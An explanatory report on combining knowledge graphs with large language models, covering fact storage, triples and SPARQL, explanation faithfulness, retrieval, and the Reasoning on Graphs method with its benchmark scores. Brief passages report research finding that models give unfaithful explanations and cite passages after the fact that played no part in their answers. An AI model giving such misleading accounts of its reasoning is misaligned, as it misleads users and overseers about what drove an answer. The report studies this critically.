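# Knowledge Graphs as a Remedy for the Poor Explainability and Updatability of Large Language Models

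## Knowledge graphs and the two weaknesses of language models

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program then picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that people can read and edit, in which each fact links two named things. Many researchers want to combine the two because critics say it is hard to see why a language model gave a particular answer and hard to add a new fact to the model. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2023) make both criticisms in *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* and offer knowledge graphs as a potential solution, since a graph stores its facts explicitly, supports reasoning that people can follow, and can take in new facts continuously. They also concede that graphs are hard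 to build and never complete.

That proposal makes two claims that need separate evidence, because a graph could make answers easier to explain without making them easier to update, or the other way round. A rise in the share of correct answers would not show that either claim is true.

### How a language model stores a fact

Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that its predictions come closer to the training text. After training on enough text about Angela Merkel, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", although nobody typed that fact in and no line of the weight file contains it. Researchers call what a model can recall from its weights alone "parametric knowledge" ("parameter" is another word for weight).

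*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers a model needs to produce an answer such as "German" for a prompt about Merkel. It tests two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, the researchers took 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly. They paired each prompt with one about somebody else, such as Bill Gates, and copied internal values from the second run into the first. If the model still answered "German" when a layer carried Gates's values, it did not need that layer's work on Merkel's name. The researchers skipped as many layers as they could without losing the correct answer. The remaining sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial encoding of the name, and often had gaps in the middle. For roughly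 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough to produce the answer.

As Hochman and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether the models use these backup routes in ordinary operation. Both models are also small by current standards. Still, anyone who searches the weights for the place where a fact is stored will probably find several places, none of which is sufficient alone. The weights also contain no readable record of the documents from which the model learned the fact.

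Models also recall information unevenly, in a fairly regular pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tests how well models recall scholarly references and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, based on the logarithms of model size and of how much the training data covers the topic. Across 16 models, the curve accounts for about 60% of the variation in recall. At the low end of the curve, models fabricate references that follow a template. Larger models improve mostly on obscure topics, where smaller models have little to recall.

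A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Its knowledge cutoff is the date of its most recent training text, which for OpenAI's GPT-5 is September 2024. The cutoff is approximate, because training text covers some subjects later and more fully than others. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that final will keep naming Argentina as the holder for as long as anyone runs it.

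A developer can update a model by training it further, which costs money and can make the model worse at other tasks. Model editing changes the weights directly so that the model outputs one new fact. The developer can also leave the weights alone and use retrieval, in which a program searches an outside store for material relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt. This material can be passages of ordinary text (text retrieval) or facts from a knowledge graph (graph retrieval).

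Retrieval leaves the old fact in the model's weights, and the model may still answer from it. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Over 47,299 prompts about capitals, the models gave the memorised city 30% of the time on average. The rate was 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders, partly because the smaller models had not memorised the founders. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. With the same model and planted statement, rewording the question made a difference of up to 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and 95 according to its body. A longer, coherent passage supporting the planted claim made all 31 models more likely to answer in line with it.

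The planted statements in that experiment are false, and a model should ideally resist the claim that London is in Poland. But a model has no direct way to tell a false statement from one that became true after its training, so it may also not use a correct update when given one.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably get around the opacity of its weights, because the reply is also generated text and can contain invented facts, just as an answer can. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer feeds into the computation of that answer, so it may well affect the result. However, nothing in the mechanism guarantees that this reasoning includes the factors that influenced the answer, and researchers have found cases where it left them out.

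### Facts as triples

Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, call the definition of a knowledge graph contentious and use a broad one in which nodes represent things in the world and edges represent relations between them. A narrower definition is enough for most work with language models. Let E be a set of entities and R a set of relation names. A knowledge graph G is then a set of triples (subject, relation, object), where the subject and object are from E and the relation is from R. In symbols, G ⊆ E × R × E.

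(Canberra, capital of, Australia) is a triple. Order matters, since (Australia, capital of, Canberra) is false, but a database could hold the same information the other way round as (Australia, capital, Canberra). Here is a small graph of six triples, treating the number 2 as an entity and a national team as its country to keep things short:

- (World Cup, reigning champion, Spain)
- (Spain, capital, Madrid)
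- (Spain, World Cup titles, 2)
- (Madrid, river, Manzanares)
- (Argentina, capital, Buenos Aires)
- (Buenos Aires, river, Río de la Plata)

Drawn on paper, the graph has an arrow from the World Cup to Spain. Other arrows run from Spain to Madrid and to the number 2, and from Madrid to the Manzanares. Argentina, Buenos Aires and the Río de la Plata form a chain that isn't connected to the rest.

A program can answer the question "What is the capital of the country that holds the World Cup?" by starting at the World Cup, the entity the question names, and following "reigning champion" to Spain, then "capital" to Madrid. Each step along a triple is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The sequence of relations without the entities, "reigning champion, then capital", is a relation path. The two triples that follow it from the World Cup to Madrid form a reasoning path. The program might first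 cut the graph down to the four triples within reach of the World Cup. Such a selection is a subgraph.

A computer can do the same thing with a formal query. The usual language is SPARQL, a standard of the web consortium W3C whose current official version dates from 2013; W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is a draft of its successor. With simplified names, and leaving out the line that defines the prefix, the World Cup question reads:

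```
SELECT ?city WHERE {
  ex:WorldCup  ex:reigningChampion  ?country .
  ?country     ex:capital           ?city .
}
```

The words with question marks are variables. The database finds every way to fill them in that turns both lines into triples in the graph. Here there is only one, with Spain as the country and Madrid as the city. Library Carpentry's *Introduction to querying* has a simpler query for a real graph, Wikidata: `wd:Q7750812 wdt:P123 ?publisher`. This query finds the publisher of Richard Feynman's book *The Meaning of It All*. `Q7750812` is the code for the book, and `P123` is the code for the relation "publisher".

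A query for Portugal's capital returns nothing from the small graph. How to interpret an empty result depends on a convention. Many classical databases adopt the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as false. Large knowledge graphs usually cannot adopt it, because they are known to be incomplete. In an example from Hogan and colleagues, a tourism graph of Chile contains no flight between Arica and Viña del Mar, but a reader cannot conclude from this that no such flight exists.

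### Wikidata, Freebase and a medical graph

Wikidata is the best-known public graph. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has hosted it since 2012. Volunteers and their software edit it, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. The company Metaweb opened Freebase, a similar, earlier graph, in 2007, and Google bought Metaweb in 2010. When Google made Freebase read-only on 31 March 2015, it contained more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities, according to *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016). Researchers still test question-answering systems on frozen copies of Freebase.

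Freebase was meant to store true facts and usually recorded no source for them. Wikidata stores claims, with references where editors supply them. These claims may contradict each other, so both sides of a border dispute can appear. When Google offered Freebase's contents to Wikidata, Wikidata's volunteers judged the overall quality too low for a direct import. For example, Freebase gave the city of Boston the type "person". Pellissier Tanon and colleagues instead built a tool that let people approve or reject the statements one at a time.

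*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph that merges 20 sources into 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relationships and covers 17,080 diseases. Its links between drugs and diseases distinguish approved uses, off-label uses and cases where a doctor should avoid the drug. Drugs and diseases are also connected by indirect paths through other kinds of node, and the paper illustrates some of these between the drug risperidone and autism.

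Building PrimeKG meant deciding what counts as one disease. Clinicians have identified three subtypes of autism, for example, while three standard medical vocabularies list 192, 37 and 6. A graph that is easy to edit still goes out of date if nobody updates it, so PrimeKG has something like a cutoff of its own. Chandak and colleagues downloaded many of its main sources between March and June 2021 and published in February 2023, with instructions for rebuilding the graph as new data arrive.

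### What "explainable" can mean

Suppose a system with access to the small graph answers "Madrid" to the World Cup question and displays the two triples that lead to that answer. Whether the triples explain the answer depends on which of three things one wants from an explanation.

One is provenance, a record of where a stated fact came from. If the triple naming Spain as champion links to a report of the final, a reader can check it. A fact's provenance is the same whichever system uses the fact, and it doesn't guarantee that the source is reliable. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues looked for web pages to support Freebase's facts and found that the facts were usually accurate, but many of the pages were social networks, shopping reviews or file-sharing sites, which Wikidata's editors do not accept as references.

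An explanation can also be a rationale that a person finds convincing. The two triples work well as this kind of explanation because they are short and lead to the answer. Researchers can study whether an explanation convinces people by showing it to them, but people can also find a wrong explanation convincing.

A faithful explanation, one that names what the answer actually depended on, is the hardest kind to supply. If the model behind the system finished training after the 2026 final, it might produce "Madrid" from its weights, even with an empty graph. The displayed triples would then be true, well sourced and persuasive, but would have played no part in the answer. One way to test for this is to change the triple to name Argentina and see whether the answer changes to Buenos Aires.

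Many papers call a reasoning path "faithful" when every triple in it exists in the graph. This property is useful, and a program can check it by looking up the triples, but it concerns only the path and the graph and does not involve the model. This report calls such a path "grounded" and uses "faithful" only for an explanation that names what the answer depended on.

Even a path grounded in the graph can fail to justify an answer. Asked for Spain's largest city, a system might answer "Madrid" and display the triple (Spain, capital, Madrid). The answer is right and the triple is in the graph, but a capital is not necessarily a country's largest city. The same reasoning would wrongly give Canberra as the largest city in Australia.

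### What "updatable" can mean

Adding a fact is the simplest kind of update. To record that Spain borders Portugal, an editor inserts one triple and touches nothing else.

Replacing a fact takes more care. Before the 2026 final, the graph would have named Argentina as reigning champion. An editor who adds Spain but forgets to remove Argentina leaves the graph with two champions, and the query above then returns two capitals. Wikidata keeps the old claim but lets editors attach dates to it and mark the current one as preferred. This works only if the program reading the graph uses those marks.

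Deleting a triple from a knowledge graph is easy, but what the deletion means is less simple. Without the triple about the champion, the graph no longer names one, but by convention most large graphs do not treat a missing fact as false. A language model attached to the graph may fill the gap from its weights, so the deletion may not stop the system from stating something false or private.

Changing one fact can also change others, and graphs handle this well when a query derives those other facts. When Spain replaces Argentina, the answer to the World Cup question changes from Buenos Aires to Madrid without anyone editing a capital, because the query follows the new triple. But Spain's total of two titles is stored in a separate triple, and if the editor had not raised it from 1, the graph would now contradict the record of the final. Stored facts that depend on a change need their own edit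 or a rule that recomputes them.

Model editing has all of these problems too, but there are no triples to inspect. A model edited to name Spain as champion should also answer "Madrid" to the two-hop question and still give the right capital for Argentina. Hochman and colleagues did not test edits, but the backup routes they found are one reason to doubt that a single local change will affect every way a model can produce the old answer.

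### How researchers score the answers

Most experiments in this field use question answering over graphs. The system receives a graph and a question in ordinary language, and returns one or more entities. Researchers compare these with an answer key, usually using two scores.

Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's top answer is correct. If a question has several correct answers, the top answer only has to match one of them.

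F1 takes the whole list of answers into account. Precision is the share of the returned answers that are correct, recall is the share of the correct answers that the system returned, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The question "Which countries border Argentina?" has five correct answers: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay. Suppose a system returns Chile, Brazil, Uruguay and Peru. Three of its four answers are correct, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the five correct answers, so recall is 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The same list scores 1 on Hits@1 because its first answer, Chile, is correct. Researchers commonly average F1 over all the questions in a test.

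Both scores depend only on whether the names a system gives match the answer key. A system that displayed no path could get 100% on each, and one that correctly answered "Madrid" to the World Cup question would lose the point if the key dated from before the 2026 final.

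## Three views of what a knowledge graph adds

Researchers who agree on how accurate a system is can still disagree about what its knowledge graph contributes. Some hold that a graph makes up for language models' poor explainability and updatability. Others, mostly people who study explanations, accept that a graph can document the evidence for an answer but deny that this explains how the model arrived at it. Still others think the benefit comes from looking up information, whatever the source, and that searching ordinary text would often work just as well. Some authors have made arguments that support more than one of these views.

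### A remedy for both weaknesses

The best-known case for graphs as a remedy is the roadmap that Pan and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in 2024. It lists the strengths and weaknesses of each technology, and nearly every weakness of one matches a strength of the other. Explainability and updatability are two of the contrasts. Another is that a model generates false statements, while experts have usually entered or checked the facts in a graph (Freebase was an exception). A model samples its answer from a probability distribution, so it may give different answers to the same question, while a query over an unchanged graph returns the same result every time. Experts can also build a graph for their field to supply specialist facts that a model lacks.

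Pan and colleagues also see weaknesses in knowledge graphs. The graphs are incomplete, and most methods for using them ignore the text attached to their entities and cope badly with new entities. Language models have broad general knowledge, handle ordinary language well and adapt to new tasks from a few examples. Pan and colleagues therefore want to combine the two technologies rather than replace one with the other.

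Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*, argue that knowledge graphs add guarantees about answers. They asked a chatbot which fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, were born in Latin America. It searched five websites and named three people, none of whom was among the four on the ACM's official list for the region. For Europe, it gave five correct names and could add no more when they asked for a complete list. The official list had 201. Chatbots have improved a lot since, but a query to a knowledge graph is guaranteed to return every match that the graph contains. One can also prove in advance that queries for "countries that are islands" and "islands that are countries" will return the same result from any graph, which nobody can prove about a language model's replies.

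Hogan and colleagues make a similar argument about corrections. If a graph lacks a fact, anyone with permission to edit can add it. To correct a model at the source, a developer would have to find the training texts behind the error, change them and train again. Even then the error might survive, because the model could have combined several texts to produce it. They also see "no principled way of ensuring the desired effects" when a developer edits the weights directly.

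*Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* (2021) adds that an explanation should suit its reader. Doctors think in terms of symptoms, conditions and guidelines, not a network's low-level features, and have no wish to understand its inner workings. Even a complete and accurate account of the network's arithmetic might be of no use to them. They need an explanation in terms of explicit medical knowledge, which a graph can hold. In the paper's example, a patient reports restless sleep three times a week. Medical knowledge links this to insomnia, and a clinical guideline links insomnia to a recommendation.

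Companies want graphs for a related reason. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) reports that Sequeda and colleagues argue from enterprise practice that a graph provides a formal framework for checking generated queries, a foundation for explaining results, and access to governed data. This argument seems strongest when the language model only translates the question into a query and the database computes the answer. The answer then cannot come from the model's weights, and the query and matching triples explain it. However, it is still unclear why the model wrote that query, and a wrong query can run without an error message.

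Most designs give the model a larger role than that. Hogan and colleagues credit graphs with transparency when people query them directly, and they compare graphs with language models working alone. Their claim therefore doesn't establish that putting triples in a model's prompt makes the model transparent. Whether it does depends on how the graph and the model are connected.

### Three ways to connect a graph and a model

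The roadmap sorts the connections into three frameworks. In "KG-enhanced LLMs" (knowledge graph-enhanced large language models), the graph helps the model. Developers can use the graph during training, while the model is answering, or to study what the model has learned.

In "LLM-augmented KGs", language models instead help build and complete the graph. Suppose a news report reads "Spain beat Argentina in the final. They had last won in 2010." To turn this into triples, a program has to recognise Spain and Argentina as entities, work out that "they" means Spain, and extract the relation between Spain and its 2010 title. Language models can do all three steps. They can also propose missing triples, either by scoring every candidate entity or by generating an entity's name, which may not be in the graph.

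This could speed up updating, but it also lets a model's errors into the store that was supposed to correct them. Pan, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), a separate team from the roadmap's, recall in *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* that Google never put the semi-automatic construction method of its Knowledge Vault project into production, partly because it fell short of 99% accuracy. A system may also display a triple as evidence even though a language model wrote it. To limit the damage, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that each stored item be labelled as observed by somebody or inferred by a program, and that ten copies of one report count as one source.

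The last framework, "Synergized LLMs + KGs", covers joint systems, and the roadmap describes two designs. In a fusion system, one network encodes the text, another encodes the graph, and the two exchange numerical values before producing an answer. In an agent system, such as Think-on-Graph, the language model explores the graph step by step. Pan and colleagues call the reasoning of agents interpretable but say that the extra modules in fusion systems lack interpretability, so they do not claim that every system containing a graph is explainable.

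### Facts in the weights or facts in the prompt

The roadmap's clearest practical distinction is between a graph that a model learns from during training and one that it uses while answering. WKLM, a training method from 2020, takes a sentence such as "The Manzanares flows through Madrid", replaces Madrid with another entity of the same type, perhaps Buenos Aires, and trains the model to detect the swap. ERNIE (2019) instead trains a model to predict which words in a sentence correspond to which entities in the graph.

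Once such training ends, the model can run without the graph. Whatever it learned from a triple is mixed into the same weights as everything else, so the graph is in effect more training data. Pan and colleagues concede that these methods "never permit knowledge updates or editing without model re-training", and *The Role Evolution of KGs in Synthesizing with LLMs* (Ma, 2025) lists the same limitation. Storing facts this way also makes the model's answers harder to explain. Gao and colleagues point out that a fact in the weights no longer has its provenance attached, so nobody can cite, audit or cleanly retract it.

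Graph retrieval keeps the graph outside the model. After an edit, the next search can return the new triple, and the program can keep a list of the triples it supplied and show it to the user. Using the graph at answer time should therefore preserve both benefits, but the design alone doesn't guarantee them. A model may still answer from memory, as Fouilhé and colleagues found with planted statements, and a list of supplied triples doesn't show which ones affected the answer.

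The roadmap still recommends training on a graph for knowledge that hardly changes, such as common sense, on the expectation that a model will make better use of knowledge it learned in training. Ma also objects that systems that consult a graph at answer time often flatten a subgraph into plain text, which discards the structure that made it useful. Training a model to use a graph differs from training it on the graph's facts. Reasoning on Graphs, for example, trains a model to propose relation paths but fetches the triples when a question arrives.

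Gao and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, in which a system converts each triple into a pair of numerical vectors, a key and a value, that the model uses directly instead of reading text. KBLaM connects more than ten thousand triples to a model with 8 billion weights, and AtlasKV extends the idea to about a billion triples with less than 20 gigabytes of GPU memory. The store stays separate from the model, so a developer can update it without retraining. But people can't read the vectors, so the approach preserves updatability much better than explainability, and somebody has to keep the original triples as the record.

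### Evidence for the answer, but no explanation of the model

The researchers who doubt that graphs explain models do not usually deny that the triples are true or useful. Their objection is about what the word "explain" requires. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, state it as a definition (RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for putting retrieved material in a prompt). A citation of a document for a generated statement is faithful if:

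- the document is among those that the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement; and
- the model causally relied on the document when it generated the statement.

They say earlier evaluations focused on support and largely overlooked reliance. The definition also applies to graphs if "document" is replaced with "triple". Unlike checking for support, checking for reliance requires an experiment on the model.

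In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) defines the faithfulness of an explanation by comparing the concepts it implies influenced the answer with the concepts that did. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful because it names something that made no difference or leaves out something that did. Matton studied the explanations models give for their own answers and found that some, on medical questions, misled readers about which evidence had influenced the answer. A reasoning path from a graph differs from these explanations, but a system that displays the path as the reason for an answer also implies that the concepts in it influenced the answer.

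In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) worry mainly about what explanations omit. In their small study of agents that explore a graph, an agent typically visited ten to twelve entities and cited about two. They argue that an explanation should cover the whole route, because the uncited entities may also have influenced the search. Their position is moderate, since removing the cited entities usually did change the answer. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) were more sceptical in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They altered the contents of graphs greatly, yet the models that used them performed about as well as before. This makes it hard to believe that the parts of a graph a model highlights explain its answers.

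A defender of graphs might reply that this standard is too strict because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, acknowledges this difficulty. Researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. That should make people cautious about calling a path either faithful or unfaithful.

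How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A doctor checking one recommendation can judge the triples on their merits and may not need to know whether the model used them. A developer who wants to know whether the system will be right about the next patient needs to know what the answer depended on, because if the model ignored the triples this time, good triples don't assure a correct answer next time.

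Supporters of graphs largely concede the point. Gao and colleagues, who want a permanent store of explicit knowledge at the centre of AI systems, write that putting cited evidence in a prompt does not show that the answer depends on that evidence. Khan, Sun and Huang (2026) are broadly enthusiastic about combining LLMs and graphs, but their tutorial, *LLMs+Graphs*, still lists explainability among the open challenges.

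### Graphs as instruments for studying models

A graph can also help with explainability by providing known facts for testing the model. The roadmap calls this probing. LAMA, from 2019, was the first method of this kind. It turns a triple such as (Obama, profession, president) into a sentence with a gap, "Obama's profession is ___", and asks the model to fill the gap. Repeating this over many triples gives an estimate of which facts the model can recall.

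Estimates of what a model knows depend on the wording of the prompt. A model that fails on "Obama is a ___ by profession" might succeed on "Obama worked as a ___", so the failure doesn't show that it lacks the fact. Later methods therefore mine or generate many phrasings. Others use medical graphs to test medical knowledge. One study in the roadmap drew unpopular facts from Wikidata and found that larger models were hardly better at recalling them. For scholarly references, however, *Predictable Confabulations* found a clear benefit of size on obscure topics, so the earlier result may not hold generally.

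Probing shows what a model can recall, which could help a developer decide where retrieval is most needed, but it does not show how the model produces a particular answer. Some of the work in the roadmap investigates that process. One study used facts from graphs to measure which words a model depends on when it fills in a blank, and found that it relied more on words close to the blank than on the words that carried the relevant knowledge. Another identified "knowledge neurons", units inside the network whose activity correlates with the expression of a fact, and tested them by suppressing and amplifying that activity.

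*"Merge Conflicts!" Exploring the Impacts of External Distractors to Parametric Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reverses the usual direction by building a graph from the model's own knowledge, so that researchers can see how its facts connect and how outside information disturbs them. The graph should include false triples if the model would output them. This is consistent with doubts about displayed paths, because the evidence about the model comes from experiments on it.

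### Retrieval with or without a graph

The remaining view starts from the fact that a graph is only one kind of store. According to *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026), retrieval systems treat retrieval as a "modular and updatable component" separate from the model's weights, and most of them retrieve text. A developer can update a text system by adding a news article, and can cite that article to the user, without converting it into triples. Pan, Razniewski and colleagues likewise mention source paragraphs and sentences as a route to explainability.

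Text may even be more up to date than a graph. Hogan and colleagues support graphs, but they credit search engines with provenance and quick updates. News usually appears as text first, and a graph with high quality standards needs people to check and structure it. Wikidata has tens of thousands of active editors in a month, far fewer than the people who post about current events, so it can lag behind on minor ones. A graph that draws on a live feed, such as sports results or share prices, can be as current as text or more so.

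In its strongest form, this view holds that language models will make graphs obsolete, since there is little point in structuring information that machines can already understand as text. Hogan and colleagues attribute this suggestion to Suri and colleagues and reject it. The recent comparisons are also more moderate. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) asks whether graph-based retrieval is "really effective" and cites an earlier study in which it did worse than text retrieval, particularly on questions that needed current facts. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) concludes that simpler methods can compete at lower overhead, and that an agent with a few specialised tools does best.

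An agent can answer multi-hop questions from text by searching repeatedly. For the World Cup question, it can search for the champion, read "Spain", and then search for Spain's capital, following two hops without a stored triple. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) finds that such searching partly makes up for the missing structure, but that graph retrieval is still stronger and more stable on complex multi-hop questions. For general questions, the paper considers text retrieval a competitive choice because it takes fewer resources to set up.

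"Graph" can mean different things in this debate. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) explains that many of the systems known as GraphRAG build their graph from a collection of documents. Such a graph is a kind of index to the text, with whatever errors its construction introduced. A poor result for this kind of index is weak evidence about Wikidata or PrimeKG, which hold curated facts that may not be in the documents. The paper also advises against treating RAG and GraphRAG as mutually exclusive.

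Switching to text also doesn't resolve the doubts about faithfulness, because a cited passage, like a triple, may have played no part in producing the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe models that write an answer first and then cite whichever passage looks close enough. They found this in roughly one in seven citations on questions about Wikipedia.

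Gao and colleagues propose what looks like a fair test. Two versions of the same model can search the same raw records and run code, with equal budgets of tokens and tool calls, but one also has a processed store of knowledge. They accept that the version with only raw records may answer single questions just as well. They expect the store to help in other cases, such as when many tasks reuse the same knowledge, when a retraction has to reach every conclusion based on the retracted claim, or when a company replaces the model.

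### Where the views part

The views differ on whether an answer depends on the path shown with it. If a graph remedies opacity, changing a triple on the path should normally change the answer, and changing triples off the path should have little effect. Those who see the path as documentation expect many exceptions.

Everyone agrees that an edit changes the graph, but they may disagree about whether it changes the model's answer. For that to happen, the search has to find the new triple, and the model has to use it instead of what it learned in training. Text retrieval has much the same requirements, with the added difficulty that old articles naming Argentina stay in the collection.

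Probably neither graphs nor text is better for every question. The arguments on both sides suggest that graphs should do better on questions that need several linked facts or a complete list, and that text should do better on recent events and anything hard to express as triples. A comparison is informative only if the graph and the text both contain the relevant facts and if it includes the cost of building the graph.

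The final question is whether knowledge graphs help the people who use them. The case for graphs in medicine rests on doctors understanding explanations in familiar terms, which no experiment on a model can confirm. A clear path through the graph might help a doctor catch a wrong answer, but Matton warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a model too much.

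## Systems that search a graph for an answer

The simplest way to connect a language model to a knowledge graph is to have the model translate the question into a formal query, for example in SPARQL, and have a database run it. Researchers call this semantic parsing. If the graph is missing even one relation that the query needs, the system can fail to return an answer.

### Translating a question into a query

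Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, give an example about which party has the majority in the country where Canberra is located. With simplified names, a model might write:

```
SELECT ?party WHERE {
  ex:Canberra  ex:capitalOf      ?country .
  ?country     ex:majorityParty  ?party .
}
```

The first line matches the triple (Canberra, capital of, Australia). But the graph in the example has no "majority party" relation, so nothing matches the second line and the database returns an empty result. It doesn't return "Australia" as a partial answer or search for a related fact. The graph does record that Anthony Albanese is Australia's prime minister, and anyone who knew his party could probably have worked out the answer from that.

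Models also write queries that a database cannot run or that use the wrong name for a relation. Freebase's relation names are hard to guess. For example, the one that links a district to its country is `location.administrative_division.first_level_division_of`. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Reasoning on Graphs* that these methods depend heavily on the quality of the generated query, since a query that fails to run produces no answer.

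Longer questions need longer queries, with more chances for a mistake. The usual tests are two sets of questions about Freebase. WebQSP has about 1,600 test questions that need one or two hops. Complex WebQuestions, or CWQ, has 3,531, and about a fifth of its questions need three or more hops. Luo and colleagues list QGG, a 2020 system that builds queries, with a Hits@1 of 73.0 on WebQSP but only 36.9 on CWQ. SR+NSM, a 2022 system that retrieves a subgraph instead, scored 68.9 and 50.2. DecAF, which generates both a query and a direct answer and combines them, reached 82.1 and 70.4.

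### Planning with relation paths

Reasoning on Graphs has the model propose relation paths, which are looser than a query. A program then searches the graph for reasoning paths that follow them, and the model uses the results to answer the question. In Luo and colleagues' example, the question is "Who is the child of Alice" and the model proposes "married to, then father of". The program finds that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is the father of Charlie. It returns this chain, and the model answers "Charlie".

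The search uses no language model. The program keeps a queue of unfinished paths, which at first contains only the entity named in the question. For the World Cup question, with the plan "reigning champion, then capital", it takes the World Cup from the queue and looks for triples whose relation is "reigning champion". It finds Spain and adds the one-step path to the queue. Next it extends that path along "capital" to Madrid, ignoring Spain's other triples, such as its number of titles. The path is now as long as the plan, so the program stores it. Every path found this way is grounded, because the program builds it from triples in the graph.

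Luo and colleagues plan with relations partly because relations change less often than the facts they connect. A plan such as "reigning champion, then capital" therefore still works after an edit to the graph, without retraining.

They describe the whole system with one equation:

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) × P(z | q)

Here q is the question, G is the graph, a is an answer and z is a relation path. P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes path z for question q, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it gives answer a after reading what the search found along z. The sum is over all possible relation paths.

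Suppose the model proposes "reigning champion, then capital" with probability 0.8 and just "reigning champion" with probability 0.2. The longer plan leads to Madrid, and after reading that path the model answers "Madrid" with probability 0.95. The shorter plan stops at Spain, but the model may have learned Spain's capital in training, so suppose it still answers "Madrid" with probability 0.5. The total probability of "Madrid" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. In practice, the system takes the three most probable relation paths, collects all the reasoning paths that match them, and puts these in a single prompt instead of computing this sum.

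The model doesn't use the graph while it plans, so G does not appear in P(z | q). It must have learned the relation names in training, so a new triple that uses an existing relation needs no retraining, but a new kind of relation might. The model can also propose a path that matches nothing in the graph. Constrained decoding, a later remedy, blocks such paths during generation.

### Learning to plan and to read paths

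An ordinary model knows neither Freebase's relation names nor how to use a list of paths, so Luo and colleagues train one model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B, on both tasks. They derive the two tasks from a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability above:

log P(a | q, G) ≥ E_{z∼Q}[log P(a | q, z, G)] − KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z | q))

Q is a distribution over good plans. The first term is the average log-probability of the right answer when the plans come from Q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's plans are from Q. The training objective rewards a large first term and a small divergence.

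During training the correct answer is known, so a program can find good plans by looking for paths in the graph between the question's entity and the answer. Luo and colleagues use the set of shortest ones, Z*, and give each the same weight. Up to a constant, the divergence then becomes a planning loss:

L_plan = −(1/|Z*|) Σ_{z∈Z*} log P(z | q)

To reduce this loss, the model has to give a high probability to every relation path in Z*. In the other task, which Luo and colleagues call retrieval-reasoning, the model receives the question and such paths and learns to produce the answer. The training data contain 216,006 planning examples and 30,465 retrieval-reasoning examples.

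This produces training data without anyone writing plans by hand, but the shortest path to an answer may not be a good reason for it. If the question is which city is Spain's largest, a one-hop path runs from Spain to Madrid along "capital", so the method would treat "capital" as a valid plan. If the graph also had a "largest city" relation, the two plans would get equal weight. Training on many other questions would probably lead the model to prefer the right relation, but the loss itself doesn't distinguish relevant paths from those that happen to reach the right answer.

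Luo and colleagues also trained their model to write explanations, using examples from ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT 2,000 questions with their paths and correct answers, so it had the answer before it wrote each explanation.

### How much the paths contributed

Reasoning on Graphs reached Hits@1 of 85.7 on WebQSP and 62.6 on CWQ. LLaMA2-Chat-7B, without the graph or the extra training, scored 64.4 and 34.6. DecAF scored higher on CWQ, at 70.4, although Luo and colleagues call their results state of the art and compare their CWQ score with UniKGQA's 51.2.

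The figures may also overstate accuracy somewhat. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same two numbers under "Hit", which counts a question as correct if the prediction contains any right answer. For Hits@1, which requires the top answer to be right, it gives 80.8 and 57.8.

To see what each part contributed, Luo and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system and measured F1:

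| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No planning, so no paths in the prompt | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths from the graph | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Every path's endpoint taken as an answer | 49.6 | 22.3 |
| Majority vote among the paths | 48.0 | 26.5 |

Without planning, the model has only the question and its own memory, so the gain from planning, about 21 points on WebQSP and 22 on CWQ, comes from the paths. This is a fairer measure of their value than the comparison with the untrained model, which also includes the effect of training on the benchmarks' questions.

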